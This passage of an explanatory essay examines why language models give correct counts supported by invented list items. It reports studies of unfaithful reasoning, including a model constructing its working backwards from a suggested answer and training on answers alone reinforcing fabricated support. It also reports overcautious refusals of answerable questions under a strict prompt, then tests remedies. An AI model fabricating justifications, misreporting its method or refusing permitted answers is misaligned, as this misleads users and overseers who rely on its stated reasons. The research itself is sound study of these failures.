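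In another case, the question was how many times in a row an agent had moved left. The model answered 3, but its explanation cited steps 97 to 100 and, after a check, counted four moves. Here too the explanation probably came after the answer, and this time it contradicted the answer instead of supporting it.

Both totals were wrong, so neither example is a correct count with false support. Li and colleagues present them as failures of agents with a separate memory, so the agents may not have had the complete record in context. The cases do show that a model's list can fail to match its stated total, even within a single short reply.

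### How models count internally

A model can give the number first only if it can produce one without writing a list, and research on the internal workings of models suggests that it can. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of a fixed width. The model keeps track of how many characters the current line contains without writing the count down. It represents the count as a position along a curve in its internal activity, and compares this position with the line width to judge whether the next word will fit.

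Hasani and colleagues (2026) found, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, that when models count items in a list, they build up the count across their layers, the successive stages of processing, and store it at the last item. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, the count becomes less precise as the list gets longer. A model with this kind of tally could have a fairly good idea that there were about four concerts without having four particular concerts ready to name.

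The items in these experiments were close together in the text. In a conversation, the concerts are spread over months and each is described differently, so the model has to recognise them before it can count them. It is not known whether the same mechanism operates in that case.

There is better evidence that a model's description of its own method can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

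That description is a valid way to add 36 and 59, but it is not process-faithful. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations and to perform it in some other way. A list of concerts could likewise be the kind of support people normally give for a count, whether or not the count came from the list.

Another case in the same work is closer to inventing list items to match a count. The researchers gave the model a suggested answer to a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate. The trace showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented that value as a step in an ordinary forward calculation. This shows that a model can construct its working from a number it already has. It was one arithmetic problem on a model from 2024, so we can't tell from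 it how often this happens when a user asks about concerts.

### Does a right answer mean the reasoning produced it?

*RFEval* (2026) tested whether models with more accurate answers also give more faithful accounts of their reasoning, using twelve open-weight reasoning models and 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task. It inserted altered reasoning into a model's output and let the model continue. The reasoning counted as faithful if it took a consistent position through to the answer and if changing it influenced what the model then concluded.

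By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Once the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks, the relationship between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and not statistically significant. A high score on counting questions is therefore poor evidence that a model got its counts from the lists it wrote beneath them.

*RFEval* measures process-faithfulness, so its 49.7% isn't a rate of invented facts. A model that ignores a false step and still gives the right answer can fail the test, even though most users would want that behavior. The finding more relevant to counting is that the answer and the stated reasons can vary separately. Both cancellation and a number that comes before the reasons would allow this.

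### What rewarding only the final answer could do

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. For questions with a definite answer, a simple rule is to reward attempts whose final answer matches the key.

Suppose a model in training answers the concert question three times. The first attempt lists the four real concerts and answers "four". The second lists three real concerts and the symphony, and also answers "four". The third omits the string quartet, lists the other three concerts accurately and answers "three". The first two attempts earn the same reward and the third earns none. Training then makes everything in the first two attempts more likely, including the symphony, and makes the third less likely, even though it contains no invented details.

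Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess, since a guess is sometimes right. On such a test, a model that says it found three concerts and isn't sure about a fourth would score lower than one that says "four".

But rewarding correct counts should also improve the lists if the model actually counts them, because accurate lists produce right numbers more often than inaccurate ones. In the earlier five-item calculation, 77% of the right counts came with a fully correct list. The reward is a weak signal of list accuracy mainly when the list has little influence on the number or when errors often cancel. It also can't correct a false date on a real concert, because the date doesn't affect the count.

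The experimental evidence for this account is mixed. *RFEval* compared models from the same family and found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary training on examples can reduce the faithfulness of the reasoning, even when accuracy does not fall. That fits the account, but models released at different stages can differ in more than the reward. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models disclose using hints hidden in a question. Training that rewarded only outcomes made them more likely to mention the hints at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

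So rewarding only the answer doesn't always make the stated reasons worse, and in that study it improved them for a while. It seems safer to say that such a reward fails to correct invented support than that it causes it. Neither experiment involved counting events in a conversation. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same counting questions, reward one for the number alone and the other for both the number and the list of events, and compare how often each invents an event.

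## Is the right number good enough?

A user who asks how many concerts they went to this year may want only the number. If the model correctly answers four but supports its count with a made-up symphony concert, it is fair to ask what harm the fabrication does.

### The case for yes

Many decisions need only a total, and often only a rough one. If a season ticket pays for itself at three concerts a year, someone who asks how many they went to last year can decide based on the answer "four", even if the list of concerts that follows is wrong. People also get details wrong when they explain their answers. A friend who says "four, the last one was in November, I think" has answered the question even if the last one was in October.

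A stronger argument rests on track record. People trust a thermometer because its past readings were right, even though they came with no explanation. The model in Yadav's full-history run answered 464 of 500 questions correctly, so it should be about as accurate on similar questions about similar histories. That estimate already accounts for any answers the model got right by luck.

Checking also takes time. To check the list properly, a user would have to find each concert in the history and then reread everything for missing ones, and by then they could have counted the concerts themselves. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations. Users seem to check more carefully when more is at stake. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*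 (2025) trusted a model's information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

A correct number seems good enough if someone uses it once and forgets it. But this assumes that new questions resemble the ones in the test, and that nobody uses the list.

### Right by luck

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) built an experiment in which the same unsupported answer is right in one version of the facts and wrong in another. Qwen3-32B received a table of five candidates and had to name the only one that qualified, or say that the evidence did not establish one. The table lacked one value that could change the answer. The instructions defined a missing value as "unknown", not "false", and the model could look up the missing one with a single request.

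Each table had two versions, which differed in a value missing from the text. In one, the value left a single qualifying candidate, so naming that candidate was correct. In the other, the value did not single out one candidate, so the same answer was wrong. The model saw identical text in both cases unless it looked the value up.

In 64 cases that required the missing value, the model looked it up 41 times and twice declined to name anyone. In the other 21 it named a candidate without checking, and was right eleven times and wrong ten times. A separate program then fetched the missing value for all 21 and let the model answer again. The model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones, which were now supported by evidence. Accuracy rose from 54 out of 64 to 64 out of 64.

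The eleven answers were correct by luck, because nothing the model had read showed whether they were right or wrong. They make up 20% of the 54 correct answers, but a grader that checks only against the reference would have grouped them with the 43 supported ones. The experiment also addresses part of the objection that lookups are wasteful. Eleven of the 21 lookups changed no answer, so they seem unnecessary if only accuracy matters, but nobody could have known which eleven to skip without already knowing the right answers.

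A larger run of 512 responses produced 33 more unsupported answers, and Bronder replayed each from the point where it occurred. The model withdrew all 33 answers when it received values that ruled them out, and kept all 33 when the values supported them. A reply of the same length with no information in it changed nothing, so being asked to continue did not cause the corrections.

The tables are small and artificial, and the near-even split between right and wrong answers comes largely from the design, which gives every table one world where the unsupported answer is right and one where it is wrong. The split doesn't show how often unsupported answers are right in ordinary use. The failure also doesn't affect every model, since Gemma 4 looked up the missing value in all 512 of its responses. None of the tasks involved a conversation or a count.

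The full-history setting also differs because the evidence is already in the input. The nearest equivalent is the deletion test described earlier, with the string quartet in one user's history and missing from another's. A model that missed the quartet will answer "four" to both users, so its accuracy depends on how many users have the quartet in their history. But if the number came from an internal tally, it reflects the history even though the list doesn't. A false list is therefore a reason to suspect that a correct count was lucky, but it doesn't prove it.

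### A false detail as a warning

Even for someone who wants only the number, a false item in the list may be a sign that the number is wrong. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions 100 times each, reasoning before every answer. They extracted the factual claims from its reasoning and checked each one with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard trivia questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every claim was true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

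Those figures pool all the questions, and a hard question could lead to both false facts and wrong answers without one causing the other. So the researchers also compared responses with and without a false fact within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the accuracy of the responses with a false fact against the accuracy of those without. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on the other set, where a slope of 1 would mean no difference. That points to a real effect, but a much smaller one than the pooled figures suggest. Part of this apparent effect may be noise, since ten responses give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and such errors tend to flatten a fitted line.

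The pooled gap may matter more to a user. Someone who spots a false detail wants to know whether to doubt the answer, and it matters little whether the detail caused the error or the question was hard. However, the model in this experiment learned the facts in training, and a model that reads events in a conversation may behave differently.

The earlier five-item calculation, which assumes independent errors, supports a similar warning about counts. If a user checks none of the entries, the count has a 46% chance of being right. If they check every entry and find all of them genuine, the chance rises to 59%. If they find exactly one false concert, it falls to 33%, which is the chance that the model also missed exactly one real concert. If they find two false concerts, it is 7%.

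### What happens to the symphony next

Conversations continue after the answer. Suppose the user asks for something else and the model works from the list it has already given:

| The user's next message | Answer from the model's list | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I went to another concert last night. What's the total now?" | 5 | 5 |
| "How many had I been to by the end of October?" | 3 | 4 |
| "How many were in November?" | 1 | 0 |
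| "I never went to a symphony. Take that off." | 3 | 4 |
| "Did you include the string quartet? Add it if not." | 5 | 4 |

Adding a new event leaves the total correct, which best supports the view that the right number is enough. The other requests expose the error. The last two are especially awkward because the user, trying to help, corrects one of two mistakes that had cancelled out, which makes the correct total wrong.

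The user might also ask who they went to the symphony with. If the model responds that it can't find the event, the user has a chance to catch the mistake. If it invents a companion instead, the history contains two false statements about the symphony, both in the assistant's messages. A later search of the conversation for "symphony" will return both, and any model given the full history will have both in its input.

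A similar problem can occur in medical records. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written notes to hospital records and had other models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses without support in the record passed from the notes into the summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect this. The researchers built the scenario from synthetic notes and hospital records that predate such tools, so the study shows how these errors can spread, but not how often they do in hospitals.

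A wrong date can also cause harm when the event is real. If the user claims a refund for a folk festival on May 14 but their ticket was for May 13, the organiser may refuse. Language models are known to get dates wrong. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), wrong dates and events in the wrong order were one of the three main types of error in summaries that were otherwise largely accurate.

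The user may even come to remember the symphony. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and a misleading chatbot increased them more. The misinformation was deliberate, and according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the researchers tested memory immediately, on material with no personal relevance. People probably resist false claims about their own evenings out better than false claims about an article, though perhaps less well when the evening was ten months ago.

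### Do people notice false support?

The harm would be limited if people usually noticed the fabrication. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some cases the researchers had inserted an invented detail into the reasoning. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

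A right verdict seems to make people less willing to report any error, but not much worse at telling invented details from real ones. When the reasoning contained an invented detail, 78% of people flagged an error if the verdict was wrong by the benchmark's labels, compared with 51% if it was right. In the control group, where the reasoning had no errors, 27% still reported one if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% if it was right. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 51 and 47 percentage points, which are nearly equal.

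About half of the participants still didn't report the fabrication, even though they had the picture in front of them and someone had just asked them to look for a mistake. A user with a year of chats has neither advantage. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, and lists of concerts are rarely hedged.

In mathematics, a right answer has a smaller effect on how well people spot flawed reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 people to grade solutions to school-level problems. People recognised flawed reasoning 74.5% of the time when the answer was right and 80.3% when it was wrong, although the two sets had different flaws. Most of the models the study tested did worse than people on flawed solutions with right answers. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of them, and the best model, Claude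 Fable 5, caught 83.4%.

In tests of four open-weight models, the researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the rest unchanged. This reversed 50.5% to 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. If a user asks a second model to check a list, the total may therefore influence its verdict.

Other experiments test whether an explanation makes people accept the answer itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people science problems that were too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted 60.9% of the right answers when they saw only the answer, and 75.0% when they also saw an explanation written afterwards to defend it. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 58%, but each figure rests on only about 100 judgments,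 so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Explanations can also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI's suggestion. They rejected 27.5% of wrong suggestions when they saw the suggestion alone and 47.5% when they also saw a model's explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the right suggestions. An LSAT question is about a paragraph long and contains everything needed to check the explanation. The people in the study by Palod and colleagues couldn't check the science. A user reading a list of last year's events is probably in between, able to check some entries from memory but few of the dates.

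Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that a reader will catch errors either. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

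None of these experiments gave people a correct count with a false list. Together they suggest that users probably wouldn't catch one reliably, particularly since the symphony brings the list up to the expected length and so removes the most obvious sign of an error.

### Where the list is the product

The right number is enough when the user will act on the total alone and a mistake would do little harm. Examples include the season ticket and a total that the user can confirm elsewhere, such as a trip cost that matches a bank statement. A bare "four" is then arguably better than "four" with an unchecked list, because it answers the question without including any false events.

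An audit is different because an auditor uses the total mainly to organise the entries. If a model reports the right sum for a year's expenses but replaces a train ticket with a hotel stay that never happened, the expense claim contains a charge with no receipt. The correct total makes the error harder to catch, because comparing it with the bank balance will show no discrepancy.

A complaint log has to hold up when someone disputes it. Suppose a tenant asks a model how many times they reported a broken boiler, and it correctly answers seven but makes up one of the seven dates it lists. If the landlord can show that the tenant made no report on that date, the other six lose credibility too. A list of only the six real dates would have served the tenant better, even though its total would have been one short.

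In a medical history, the dates can matter more than the count. A patient might have had four migraines since spring, three before a change of medication and one after. If the model gives two of the earlier migraines dates after the change, the total is still four, but the new medication appears to have made the migraines worse.

Even here, a justification doesn't have to match the source word for word. The review instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tell reviewers to check whether an AI-written note would give a clinician a different understanding of the patient than the conversation supports. Harmless rewording passes, but reviewers must flag a duration or quantity that the patient never gave. Under this rule, a model could call a jazz trio a jazz band in the concert example. If the source says a festival was "last weekend" and the model writes "May 14", whether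 that passes would depend on what the reader needs the date for.

That need can change after the model has answered. A freelance music critic might ask about the year's concerts out of curiosity in December, then copy the same list into a tax return in April.

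## What reduces invented justifications?

A remedy can make a model's counts more accurate without making its justifications more reliable, or improve the justifications without improving the counts. Most tests measured only the counts, so the effect of each remedy below on the justifications has to be checked separately.

### Asking for evidence

The easiest remedy is to ask the model where in the text its answer comes from. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 50 of their news questions, with all the needed articles in the context. They asked each question twice, changing only whether the model also had to cite the supporting lines by number.

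| Model | Correct, answer only | Correct, answer with citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 78% |

Each question is worth two points, so Sonnet 4.5 gained a net seven questions, GPT-5 gained two and Gemini 3 Flash lost one. Only Sonnet's gain is large enough to take seriously. When a search program chose the text, Sonnet 4.5 again did better with citations, by 6 to 24 points at all six sizes of search result, while the other two models' scores rose or fell by at most six points.

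In the test with facts planted in long book texts, the Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points at lengths from 300,000 to 900,000 characters, and GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. The prompts also differed in other wording, so citing may not account for the whole gain. Banerjee and colleagues think that citing works as a scaffold for reasoning. That seems plausible, because the sample response in their prompt puts the line numbers before the answer, so a model that copies the format has to choose its evidence first.

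None of this shows that asking for citations improves the justification. The answer-only prompt produces no justification to compare with, and most of the correct news answers had incomplete citations.

A citation can be incomplete because a model writes it by predicting text, as it writes everything else, and nothing forces the cited line numbers to match the lines that influenced the answer. Outside knowledge explains only some of the gaps. In the book test, o3-mini cited the line about what a dish contains in 88.4% of cases and the line about a character's diet in only 54.9%, although a fictional character's diet, unlike a dish's ingredients, isn't something a model can know from training. Some of the cases missing the diet line may be wrong answers, but others are probably answers that used the line without citing it. A citation can also be wrong even though the passage is real, as in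 the earlier example of the passage about tickets to a single show.

Citations help with counts mainly because they can be checked. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the turn the model named. This can expose an invented symphony, since no turn mentions it, but it can't reveal a string quartet that the model left out of the count.

### Telling the model not to make things up

Developers often tell models in the prompt not to guess. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured how this affects four models. They planted made-up facts in Balzac's novels, shortened to fit each model, and asked 30 questions at a time. Some answers were stated in the text, some had to be inferred, and some were absent. The stricter of two prompts told the model to answer "Not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, prohibited assumptions, and ended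 with "Don't make it up."

These are the results at each model's maximum input length, first with the standard prompt and then with the strict one:

| Model | Stated facts found | Correct inferences | Free of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
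| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The instruction barely affected three of the models. ChatGPT-5-mini fabricated much less, but it also began refusing to answer questions whose answers were in the text, and its score on inferences fell by 20 points. The tradeoff was much better averaged over all input lengths, with its fabrication-free score rising from 74.1% to 89.8% and correct inferences falling only from 95.8% to 92.1%. So the instruction seems worthwhile for this model on shorter inputs, but does more harm near its length limit.

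A model that refuses every question would score 100% on the last measure. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that refusals explain ChatGPT-5-mini's high score, but they probably explain only part of it. If the model had refused at random, it would have had to refuse about 19% of questions to lose as many stated facts as it did. Refusing 19% of the unanswerable questions would have raised its score from 73% to about 78%, not to the 90% it reached. The rest of the improvement suggests that the model could tell, to some extent, which facts were missing.

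Over-caution causes more errors in counts than in answers that depend on a single fact. If a count depends on five stated facts and ChatGPT-5-mini finds each one independently at the rates above, it finds all five 56% of the time with the standard prompt and 19% with the strict one. It would often undercount, even though every item it listed was true. Undercounting is more likely when the evidence is indirect. The LongMemEval user says they have been playing a black Stratocaster a lot but never says they own it, so a model told to avoid assumptions may leave it out.

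Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect that softer wording would lose fewer correct answers but allow more invented justifications, though they didn't test this. The four models are also out of date, and the differences between them are a good reason to test any such instruction on the model that will use it.

### Letting a program count

TallyMem, Yang and colleagues' system for agent logs, takes the counting away from the language model. Before anyone asks a question, it turns the log into a table with one row per step. A program fills in the mechanical columns, such as the type of action. A language model adds the object involved and whether the action succeeded, and it must quote the log to support each outcome. If the quotation isn't in that step, the outcome becomes "unknown", but the row stays in the table.

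For each question, a model writes a short query that specifies which steps to search, which events qualify, and whether to count, list or group them. An ordinary program then runs the query. For the 150-step log described earlier, the query selected every action at every step and grouped the actions by type. The program returned the count for each type, with the step numbers. Qwen3-32B received these results along with excerpts from the log and reported all eight counts correctly. With the excerpts alone, it had reported 18 "examine" actions when there were five.

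The program discards a query if one of its search terms never occurs in the relevant column, or if a count matches no steps. An empty result may mean only that the query used the wrong word, so TallyMem doesn't treat it as proof that the answer is zero.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways for Qwen3-32B to answer: reading the history, reading selected excerpts, and reading the excerpts plus the program's results.

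| Test | History | Excerpts | Excerpts and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled probe (645 questions) | 49.3% | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| AMA-Bench, agent logs (2,496 questions) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| MINTEval, software repositories (776 questions) | 39.2% | 35.2% | 49.0% |
| MINTEval, counting questions only | 52.5% | 31.1% | 47.5% |

The history column understates how well a model can do when it reads the full history, because many histories were too long for the model and had their middle sections cut. On the probe, this happened to every log from software work.

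The gain on AMA-Bench is small because most of its questions don't need a count. TallyMem added computed results to only 212 of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 43.9% to 59.4%. On MINTEval, the program helped most with questions about the order of files and the past values of variables. It did not beat full-history reading on the counting questions, where reading scored five points higher, though the difference is not statistically significant.

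For short lists, a simple instruction may do just as well. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, a model that reasons before it answers, when it read the excerpts with and without an instruction to list the relevant steps first:

| Events to combine | Excerpts | Excerpts, list first | Excerpts and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 75.3% | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| 16–100 | 64.7% | 71.6% | 66.7% |
| More than 100 | 10.8% | 18.9% | 62.2% |

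Many of the counts people ask for in conversations belong in the first row. The program is essential only for very long lists, although the instruction didn't help every model. For gpt-oss-120b, combining the program and the instruction worked best, with 76.3% of the 630 questions in this test answered correctly.

The program has a clearer advantage for the justification, because the step numbers it returns are the events it counted. On the probe, those steps matched the true set exactly for 558 of 634 questions, or 88%. This figure is slightly generous because the scoring used the best match when a query returned several sets. The model that writes the final answer can fail to use the program's results, as when Qwen3-8B recounted the steps itself. A developer can avoid that by printing the program's number directly.

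### When the definition is wrong

With the counting automated, the most common remaining mistake is a wrong definition of what to count. Yang and colleagues examined TallyMem's errors on the diagnostic questions, excluding those caused by the answer key or the grader and those with no clear cause. Of the 104 left, 51 came from the query, 21 from wrong rows in the table, 21 from the final answer, 11 from parts of the question that the query didn't cover, and none from running the query.

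Some of the faulty queries were carelessly written, such as a search for "drawer 1" that also matched "drawer 10". Others were based on a misreading of the question. When asked which containers the agent had interacted with, the system included every step that visited or looked at one, but the expected answer covered only opening and closing.

More attempts don't help much, because the model tends to repeat its choice. Having it write five queries and keep the results that agreed gave 414 correct answers out of 630, compared with 416 (66.0%) for one query. Letting it write any Python program lowered the score to 62.1%. Adding a general rule that questions about changes should count only steps with a recorded change raised the score on the container questions from 4 to 12 out of 26.

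Unlike a miscount, a wrong definition is visible, because the query shows what was counted and the result lists the steps. A reader can then object to a particular condition. In a conversation, the equivalent might be "live music, attended or planned: 5". A user who sees that can say that planned shows don't count, but a bare "five" wouldn't tell them that planned shows were included. For questions about modifications to a file, replacing the model's query with one that excluded viewing raised accuracy from 75.0% to 97.2%.

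All these tests used histories already divided into separate steps or commits, but conversations aren't divided by event. One concert might appear as a ticket purchase in March, a complaint about parking in May and a fond memory in August, and a single message might mention three shows. A model would have to turn these remarks into rows before a program could count them, and it could invent a concert or leave one out. The program would then count the rows correctly, but the total could still be wrong.

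The AMA-Bench results give some reason for caution. Of the 26 extra correct answers that TallyMem gained on the diagnostic questions, 24 came from simulated homes, where every action has a fixed format. It gained nothing on logs of web browsing, and one source of harmful results was a table in which the same page element had different names in different steps. Users also often refer to the same thing in different ways, for instance when they mention "the folk festival" and later call it "that weekend in the mud".

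### Training on the reasoning as well as the answer

Unlike prompts and programs, training changes the model, so it could affect how often the model invents justifications if the reward depends on the reasons the model gives.

Pham and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on questions about supplied text. In one version, the reward depended only on the answer. In the other, a second model also scored whether the context supported each step of the reasoning. They then had a judge model rate the steps:

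| Model size | Faithfulness before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answer reduced faithfulness in two of the three models, which supports the concern that such training can reinforce invented reasons. Adding the step reward improved both faithfulness and answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on questions that require linking facts across passages rose from 53.2 to 60.2 with the answer reward alone, and to 63.5 with both rewards.

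The gain in faithfulness over the untrained model shrinks to about one point for the two larger models. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was also one of the three models whose labels trained the step scorer, so the trained models may partly have learned to score well with that judge. A second judge ranked the three versions in the same order at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and also favoured the combined reward at 4 billion, but a model from its family had also helped produce the labels.

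Mang and colleagues used a different reward to discourage "miracle steps" in mathematics, their term for unsupported leaps from a confused derivation to the correct result. The model often seems to have the answer already. When the researchers made it answer immediately, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed working.

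For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must establish. A small reward model then scored each solution against the rubric from 0 to 10. Compared with training on answers alone, training on these scores cut miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one correct answer also rose.

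Errors that don't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. This is a problem for counting tasks, because a false date on a real concert is that kind of error. About 18% of the correct answers that received the reward model's top score also had unsound working. The model's rubrics exist only for mathematics, and a rubric for a conversation would need to list the real events.

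### Rewarding the right evidence in long inputs

Work from 2026 applies the same idea to long texts. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, explain why rewarding only the answer is a slow way to teach a model to find evidence. In their analysis, the learning signal for selecting a needed passage is at most

p(1 − p) × δ × P

where p is the model's current chance of selecting the passage, δ is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward, and P is the chance that the model has already selected the other evidence that makes it useful. Suppose a count depends on five passages, all of them necessary, and the model selects each with probability 0.3. The other four are then present in only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of attempts, so selecting the fifth almost never earns anything.

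One remedy is to have the model name the relevant passages before it answers, and to reward it for choosing the right ones. The reward for this selection is based on an F-score, which combines precision and recall and gives more weight to recall. The model receives a tenth of the F-score whether or not its answer is right, and the other nine tenths only if it is right.

The three training attempts at the concert question show the effect. We assume that each real concert has its own passage, the symphony comes with an irrelevant one, and a correct answer earns 1 point.

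| Attempt | Answer reward only | With the evidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Four", with the four real concerts | 1 | 2.00 |
| "Four", with three real concerts and the symphony | 1 | 1.75 |
| "Three", with three real concerts | 0 | 0.08 |

The invented symphony now lowers the score, so the first two attempts no longer get the same score. But the truthful undercount still scores almost nothing. The reward also checks only which passages the model selects, so a false statement about them, such as a wrong date, doesn't lower the score.

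When training rewarded only the answer, the model's ability to find the right passages soon stopped improving, but with the evidence reward it kept rising along with accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model went from 73.17 to 88.90 on RULER-QA, a set of questions over long inputs, and from about 40 to 46.5 on LongBench v2, a harder and more varied test.

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, let the model revise its evidence. It can add a passage, link two passages, or drop one that turns out to be misleading. Each addition or removal earns a reward if it makes the correct answer easier for a separate, fixed model to predict. On LongBench v2, this did better than rewarding the answer alone or rewarding the answer and the final set of evidence:

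| Model | Before training | Answer only | Answer and evidence | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 32.0% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 48.8% |

The trained models also kept more of the needed evidence and fewer distractors, so both the answers and their support improved. But I would be wary of using this reward unchanged for counting.

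Listing a fourth concert makes the answer "four" easier to predict, whether or not that concert happened. Training would therefore also have to check that every quotation comes from the source.

That check is simplest if the model quotes its evidence word for word before it reasons, which is the format in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). The method also trains a separate model to score evidence quality. *LongR* (2026) warns that such learned scores can be unstable and need expensive retraining as the main model changes. An exact comparison between a quotation and its source avoids both problems.

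### A procedure for counting over a conversation

Someone who needs a reliable count today can combine the parts that don't require training:

1. **List the candidates with turn references.** State what counts, such as "concerts I attended in person". Ask the model for every possible match, including doubtful ones, with the turn number and an exact quotation. Then run a second pass that looks only for events missing from the list.
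2. **Verify each item.** Have a program confirm that the quotation appears in the cited turn. Then have a person or a second model read the surrounding messages and decide whether they support the item and each of its details. If the user said only "last weekend", keep those words instead of a date.
3. **Remove duplicates.** Merge entries that describe the same event, and keep all their turn references so that someone can undo a bad merge.
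4. **Count by code.** Let a program count the verified entries, or add up their amounts, and print the result.
5. **Report what remains unverified.** Show doubtful items separately, with the reason for the doubt, and leave them out of the total.

The second pass matters because removing the symphony without finding the string quartet makes a correct total wrong. Verification should still help on average. In the earlier five-item calculation, removing every false item would raise the share of correct counts from 46% to 59%. If the second pass also found half of the missing items, the share would rise to about 77%. These gains would be smaller if the checker also rejected real concerts.

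Researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly on documents and logs, so the full sequence still needs testing on real conversations. For a count that nobody will reuse, the first step may be enough. For a count that matters more, such as one for a tax return or a complaint log, the answer might also list its evidence and any uncertain cases, as in this example about concerts: "Four concerts, listed below with the messages that mention them. You also bought a ticket for a choir concert in November, but you never said whether you went."
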